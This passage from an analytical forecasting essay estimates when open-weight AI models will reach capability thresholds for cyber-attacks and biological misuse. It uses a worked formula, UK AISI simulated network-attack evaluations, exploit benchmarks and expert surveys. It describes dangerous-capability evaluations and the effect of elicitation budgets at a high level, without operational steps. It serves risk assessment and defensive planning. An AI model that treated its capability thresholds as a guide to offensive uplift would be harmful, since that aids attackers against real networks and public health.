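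None of these trends is reliable enough to extrapolate a year or more ahead. The Mythos case suggests that, for a newly demonstrated cyber skill, the usual lag is a better first guess than the usual lag plus the whole jump. But that is only one well-documented jump, and the GPT-4 case suggests the opposite.

### Release decisions as a separate delay

A developer can finish a capable model and wait to release it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.7 months after the announcement, and therefore 6.1 months after Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the model. Lambert gives a delay of 6 to 18 months in Interconnects, partly because he counts from when a closed company first has a capability.

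scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July because American developers were holding back stronger models. Governments had some part in this. In late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the beginning of September, less than seven weeks after Kimi K3, which fits the suspicion without proving it.

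Delaying a closed model's release can shorten the lag measured from that release without making the open-weight crossing happen any sooner. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in month 0 and open-weight developers, working independently, match it in month 7. The lag is seven months if the closed model is released immediately, but only four if its developer waits three months. A forecaster who adds the old seven-month lag to the delayed release date will predict month 10, three months too late. But if the open-weight developers need the closed model's outputs, the wait delays them too, and month 10 may be right.

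Open-weight developers also hold models back. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would keep the weights private for two weeks of safety testing because of the model's hacking skills. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) confirms that the weights were on the hosting site Hugging Face from 28 August, 14 days later. Kimi K3's weights were due 11 days after its launch with no announced safety hold, so Z.ai's hold added little to an ordinary delay.

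Two weeks of early access helps the partners who get it, but it hardly changes a forecast that is uncertain by months. In a post on X reported by Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after release. The licence adds little control because, according to Ifeng, it requires a security review only from organisations with over $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service.

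A decision to stop publishing weights would matter far more. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after seeing DeepSeek's success with R1. If the leading Chinese developers had all kept their 2026 models closed, the best open-weight model in December might have been Amazon's Ergo, whose lag on Raschka's measure was nearly three times that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight crossing would have come months later, even though the Chinese models would have been just as capable.

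## A worked forecast, and what its date depends on most

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster wants to predict when an open-weight model will be capable enough for a particular misuse. The forecaster measures capability on an invented index that behaves like Epoch AI's, where the best closed model scores 150. They have to guess the other four inputs, and give each a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

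| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold (h) | 165 | 155 to 175 |
| Points that skilled elicitation adds to a published score (E) | 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Pace of the closed frontier (g) | 15 points a year | 12 to 20 |
| Lag at the threshold (L) | 6 months | 3 to 9 |

The numbers are illustrative but similar to real ones. Fifteen points a year is close to how fast scores on Epoch AI's index rose in 2025, though closed models have improved faster since. The lag range covers most of the estimates published in 2026. The threshold range is wide because nobody has established what index score any real misuse requires.

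If F is the best closed score today,

open-weight crossing date = today + (h − E − F) / g + L

Skilled users can add 5 points to a model's published score, so a published score of 160 is enough to reach the threshold of 165. Closed models are 10 points short of 160 and gain 1.25 points a month, so they reach it in eight months. Open-weight models reach it six months later, on 1 March 2028.

The formula is based on the assumption that open-weight developers follow closed ones, so faster progress at the frontier makes both crossings happen sooner. A forecaster who thinks the two groups progress independently would need to extend the open-weight trend instead.

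### Changing one input at a time

Moving each input to the ends of its range, with the others at their best guesses, gives these crossing dates:

| Input changed | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold: 155 or 175 | 1 July 2027 | 1 November 2028 | 16 months |
| Elicitation: 10 points or none | 1 November 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 8 months |
| Lag: 3 or 9 months | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 | 6 months |
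| Pace: 20 or 12 points a year | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2028 | 4 months |

At 15 points a year, a 5-point error in the threshold moves the date by four months, as long as the lag Epoch AI measured on its general index in May 2026. Five points is a small error, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 3.5 points apart on that index and few people could say which of the two a given misuse requires.

The pace has little effect on the date here because closed models are only 10 points below the threshold. If the threshold were 195, they would be 40 points below it, and the same uncertainty about pace would move the date by eight months in either direction.

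The allowance for elicitation could easily be too small. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured the hacking tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Task length was doubling every 5.7 months, so the gain from the higher token limit equalled about ten months of progress. Open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months in the same study, so the token limit mattered more than the lag.

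Ten months of progress is 12.5 points on the invented index. With E at 12.5 instead of 5, the crossing moves from March 2028 to September 2027. (A forecaster who set the threshold using tests with generous budgets has already allowed for this and shouldn't do it again.)

### Crossings fall on release dates

The formula treats progress as a smooth line, but the best open-weight score changes only when somebody publishes a better model, so the rule that 5 points equals four months holds only on average. Suppose one release on 1 December 2027 scores 159 and the next, on 1 April 2028, scores 164. The threshold for the misuse is a published score of 160, so open-weight models cross it on 1 April. Lowering the threshold by one point would move that date four months earlier, to 1 December, while raising it by four points wouldn't change the date.

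The lag in the worked example is measured at a fixed threshold, so it already includes the average wait for a release. With a new open-weight leader every four months, open-weight models can still cross the threshold up to two months before or after the date given by the smooth trend.

Forecasters also need to specify which release date counts. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot AI launched the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. A forecast that an open-weight model would reach K3.1 Pro's level "by the end of October" would be right by the launch date but wrong by the promised date for the weights. If the misuse depends on running a private copy, the forecast should use the date the weights are released.

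A developer can also keep a particular release from crossing a threshold by weakening the relevant skills. If a cut in hacking skills like the one described in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) leaves a model just below the threshold, the crossing is delayed until the next release, or until a user trains the ability back in.

### From separate errors to a range

With every input at its late end, the crossing comes in November 2029. With every input at its early end, it comes today. But the guesses are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the forecaster can square them, add the squares and take the square root. The errors, in months either side of the best guess, are 8 for the threshold, 4 for elicitation, 3 for the lag, 2 for the pace and 2 for release dates:

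√(8² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2²) = √97 ≈ 10 months

The 90% range therefore runs from about May 2027 to January 2029. The probability of a crossing is 37% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2028.

Because the errors are squared, the largest one accounts for most of this 20-month range. Knowing the lag exactly would shorten it by only about one month, while halving the uncertainty about the threshold would shorten it by almost six. But most published measurements are of the lag, because comparing two models is much easier than finding out what an attacker needs.

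When the threshold is something a closed model has already been seen to do, h is no longer a guess and the date that model crossed the threshold is on record. The lag then becomes the main source of error.

### Adding a lag to the Mythos date

UK AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, tests that simpler case. Claude Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. Adding UK AISI's 2025 estimate of a 6-to-10-month lag to that date gives a forecast of 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027. Its newer estimate of 4 to 7 months gives 7 August to 7 November 2026.

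Kimi K3 finished the network in July, and UK AISI and CAISI expected its weights to be released by July 27. That date is 11 days before the newer range begins and ten weeks before the older one does.

Nobody outside UK AISI could have made either forecast in April, because the 2025 measurements were internal. By the time UK AISI published both ranges in July, Moonshot had announced when it would release the weights. The closest public estimate came on 4 June, when Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quoted Andrew Strait of UK AISI as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Adding that to the Mythos date gives a range of 7 September to 7 November, which starts six weeks too late.

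Release dates probably explain part of the miss. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than February's Opus 4.6, which never finished in UK AISI's tests, so occasional success seems to require only slightly more ability than Opus 4.6 has. Closed models skipped that level in April. If a closed model slightly better than Opus 4.6 had come out in early March and finished once, the lag would have been almost five months and the newer range would have been right.

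### The same method on stricter thresholds

In later tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview that Shah described in May became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* confirms.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes UK AISI's harder networks. "Doing Life" has antivirus software on every machine and takes 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2. "Zero Energy" has no deliberately included route to the end, and a security review had found no way in. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did in every completed run.

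| Threshold | Closed models by | Adding 4 to 7 months | Adding 6 to 10 months | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 | late July 2026 |
| Finishes The Last Ones in most runs | 13 May 2026 | September to December 2026 | November 2026 to March 2027 | probably by 4 November 2026 |
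| Finishes Cooling Tower at least once | 13 May 2026 | September to December 2026 | November 2026 to March 2027 | no published result |
| Finishes Doing Life at least once | 9 June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 | December 2026 to April 2027 | 4 November 2026 |
| Finishes Zero Energy at least once | 8 December 2026 | April to July 2027 | June to October 2027 | none yet |

The forecast using the newer lag range was slightly late for the easiest threshold and right for the two stricter ones whose outcomes are known. The forecast using the older range was late for all three, though by only nine days for finishing The Last Ones in most runs. On that network, the lag was 3.6 months for a single success and up to 5.7 months for success in most runs, so a forecaster should not apply a lag measured at one success rate to another.

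The Doing Life result is weaker evidence than it looks. UK AISI built the network after Mythos 5 came out, so nobody could have made this forecast in June. An earlier closed model might also have been able to finish the network, which would make the true lag longer. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Faisal's figure of about four and a half months matches the October launch, but counting to the release of the weights gives almost five.

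First successes are also partly luck. On a harder version of Doing Life, where the model starts outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten runs and Mythos 5 never did. This is weak evidence that the open-weight model reached the threshold first, because if both models had a 10% chance of finishing each run, there would be about a 45% chance that one finished at least once in ten runs and the other never did.

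For Zero Energy, 8 December is only the date of UK AISI's publication. The GPT-6 Astra models existed earlier, so the forecast window should probably start earlier too. They also cleared the threshold by a wide margin, and Kimi K3's case suggests that an open-weight model could occasionally succeed well before it matches them. Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. A year-long window is easier to get right than a three-month one, but less useful to someone deciding when defences have to be ready.

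### What people predicted about hacking

Soon after the April announcement, several people predicted when Mythos-level hacking would spread. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected similar closed models within months and Chinese open-weight ones "a year to a year and a half later", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor estimated "something like six months" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

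| Forecaster | Made in | Subject | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | April 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | April to October 2027, or later |
| Alex Stamos | April 2026 | open-weight models | October 2026 |
| Andrew Strait | June 2026 | open-weight models | September to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | many other companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits on 28 August, and another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up at attacking simulated networks by 4 November. Clark expected open-weight developers to take at least five months longer than they did on either test. Stamos's forecast was within about six weeks of both dates. Strait's was right if judged by network attacks and slightly late if judged by exploits.

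Anthropic's forecast is the hardest to score. Before it was made, some people already considered GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI noted in June. By the time the window opened in December, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each had a model that matched Mythos Preview on at least one serious test. Whether three companies count as "many", and whether matching on one test makes a model "Mythos-class", is a matter of judgment. The forecast was still more specific than Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said only that such models would arrive "soon".

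A correct description of the present can also mislead people about the date. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Kimi K3's result of 0 out of 41 that month supports him, but GLM-5.3 arrived within two months. In the same article, Srinivas Mukkamala of Securin said frontier capability becomes open-weight "in a few weeks", which is shorter than almost any measured lag.

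The website Citizen Hacker made a forecast that was easier to check. It projected when any publicly available model, open-weight or closed, would reach Mythos Preview's exact scores, including 83.1% on CyberGym. By Z.ai's own figures, the open-weight GLM-5.3 passed that score 143 days after the Mythos announcement. The site had also found that the open-weight lag on a coding benchmark fell from 440 days to 106 in about two years. Adding 106 days to the announcement date would have given 22 July, about five weeks too early. The site's own projections used only five or six data points, and a model that matches one of Mythos Preview's scores may still not be capable enough for a given misuse.

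### What people predicted about biology

Forecasts in biology have missed by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Most predicted that a model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

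The error mattered because the same experts thought this milestone would make a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths much more likely. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. Many of them would have considered the problem urgent, rather than one for the 2030s, had they known the current scores. Testing the best available model first and showing respondents the result would probably have prevented much of the error.

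A later survey found the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices tried to complete three core tasks with or without AI models.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
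| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and were the furthest off, although there were only 17 of them. The two surveys suggest that experts underestimate how fast models' test scores will rise but overestimate how much models with those scores will help novices. A forecaster who relies on expert opinion for both the threshold and the pace could therefore predict a date that is too early or too late, though the two errors might also cancel.

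Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts for repeats of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, respondents expected 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They said that a success rate of 25% with models, against 5% without, would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a regulator set the threshold at a doubling of that risk, these answers would imply that the risk won't reach it until well after 2030, though the first survey gives reason to doubt that forecast.

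For 2026, the middle half of the respondents gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. This band shows how much the forecasters agree with one another, not the range in which the trial's result should fall. If 77 people use models in the repeat trial and the true success rate is exactly 7%, the result will land in the band only 18% of the time, because that requires exactly five successes.

Another forecast, from the second half of 2025, gave median dates for several biological thresholds, including late 2025 for models being able to help novices with known weapons and late 2026 for helping experts develop novel ones. The first is unresolved, because no trial has demonstrated it. The second date looks too early so far, because Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the company's threshold for novel weapons.

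That second date relied partly on software tasks. The forecast supposed that a model able to complete eight-hour expert tasks fairly reliably could help with novel research, and expected models to complete such software tasks half the time by about April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could already manage tasks of about 12 hours at that rate. The proxy arrived early, but the biological capability has not clearly followed. (Missing one median date doesn't make a forecast bad, since half of all events should come later than their medians.)

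### What a forecast should state

Most of these forecasts were hard to score because they left something out. A usable one states:

- the misuse, since finding flaws, exploiting them and taking over a network had different crossing dates;
- the actor, including which steps they can do without the model;
- the success rate, since one success in ten came months before success in most runs;
- the test, with a score or result that anyone can check;
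- the elicitation, including the token budget and whether users may retrain the model;
- the scoring rule, including which release date counts and what happens if nobody runs the test.

For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that by 30 June 2027 developers will have published the weights of a model that can finish Zero Energy in at least 3 of 10 runs. The model would start with network access, get no human help or further training, and use up to 200 million tokens per run. UK AISI's published results would settle the question. If UK AISI had published none by the end of September 2027, the forecast would be void.

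The Brier score measures a forecast's error as (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the crossing in the worked example came on 1 April 2028, the 37% forecast for the end of 2027 would score 0.14 and the 95% forecast for the end of 2028 would score 0.0025.

One crossing is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and waiting for it wastes time. The worked example also includes a prediction that closed models will score 160 by 1 September 2027, which people can check six months before the open-weight date. If closed models reach that score only in December, the same six-month lag moves the open-weight crossing to June 2028.
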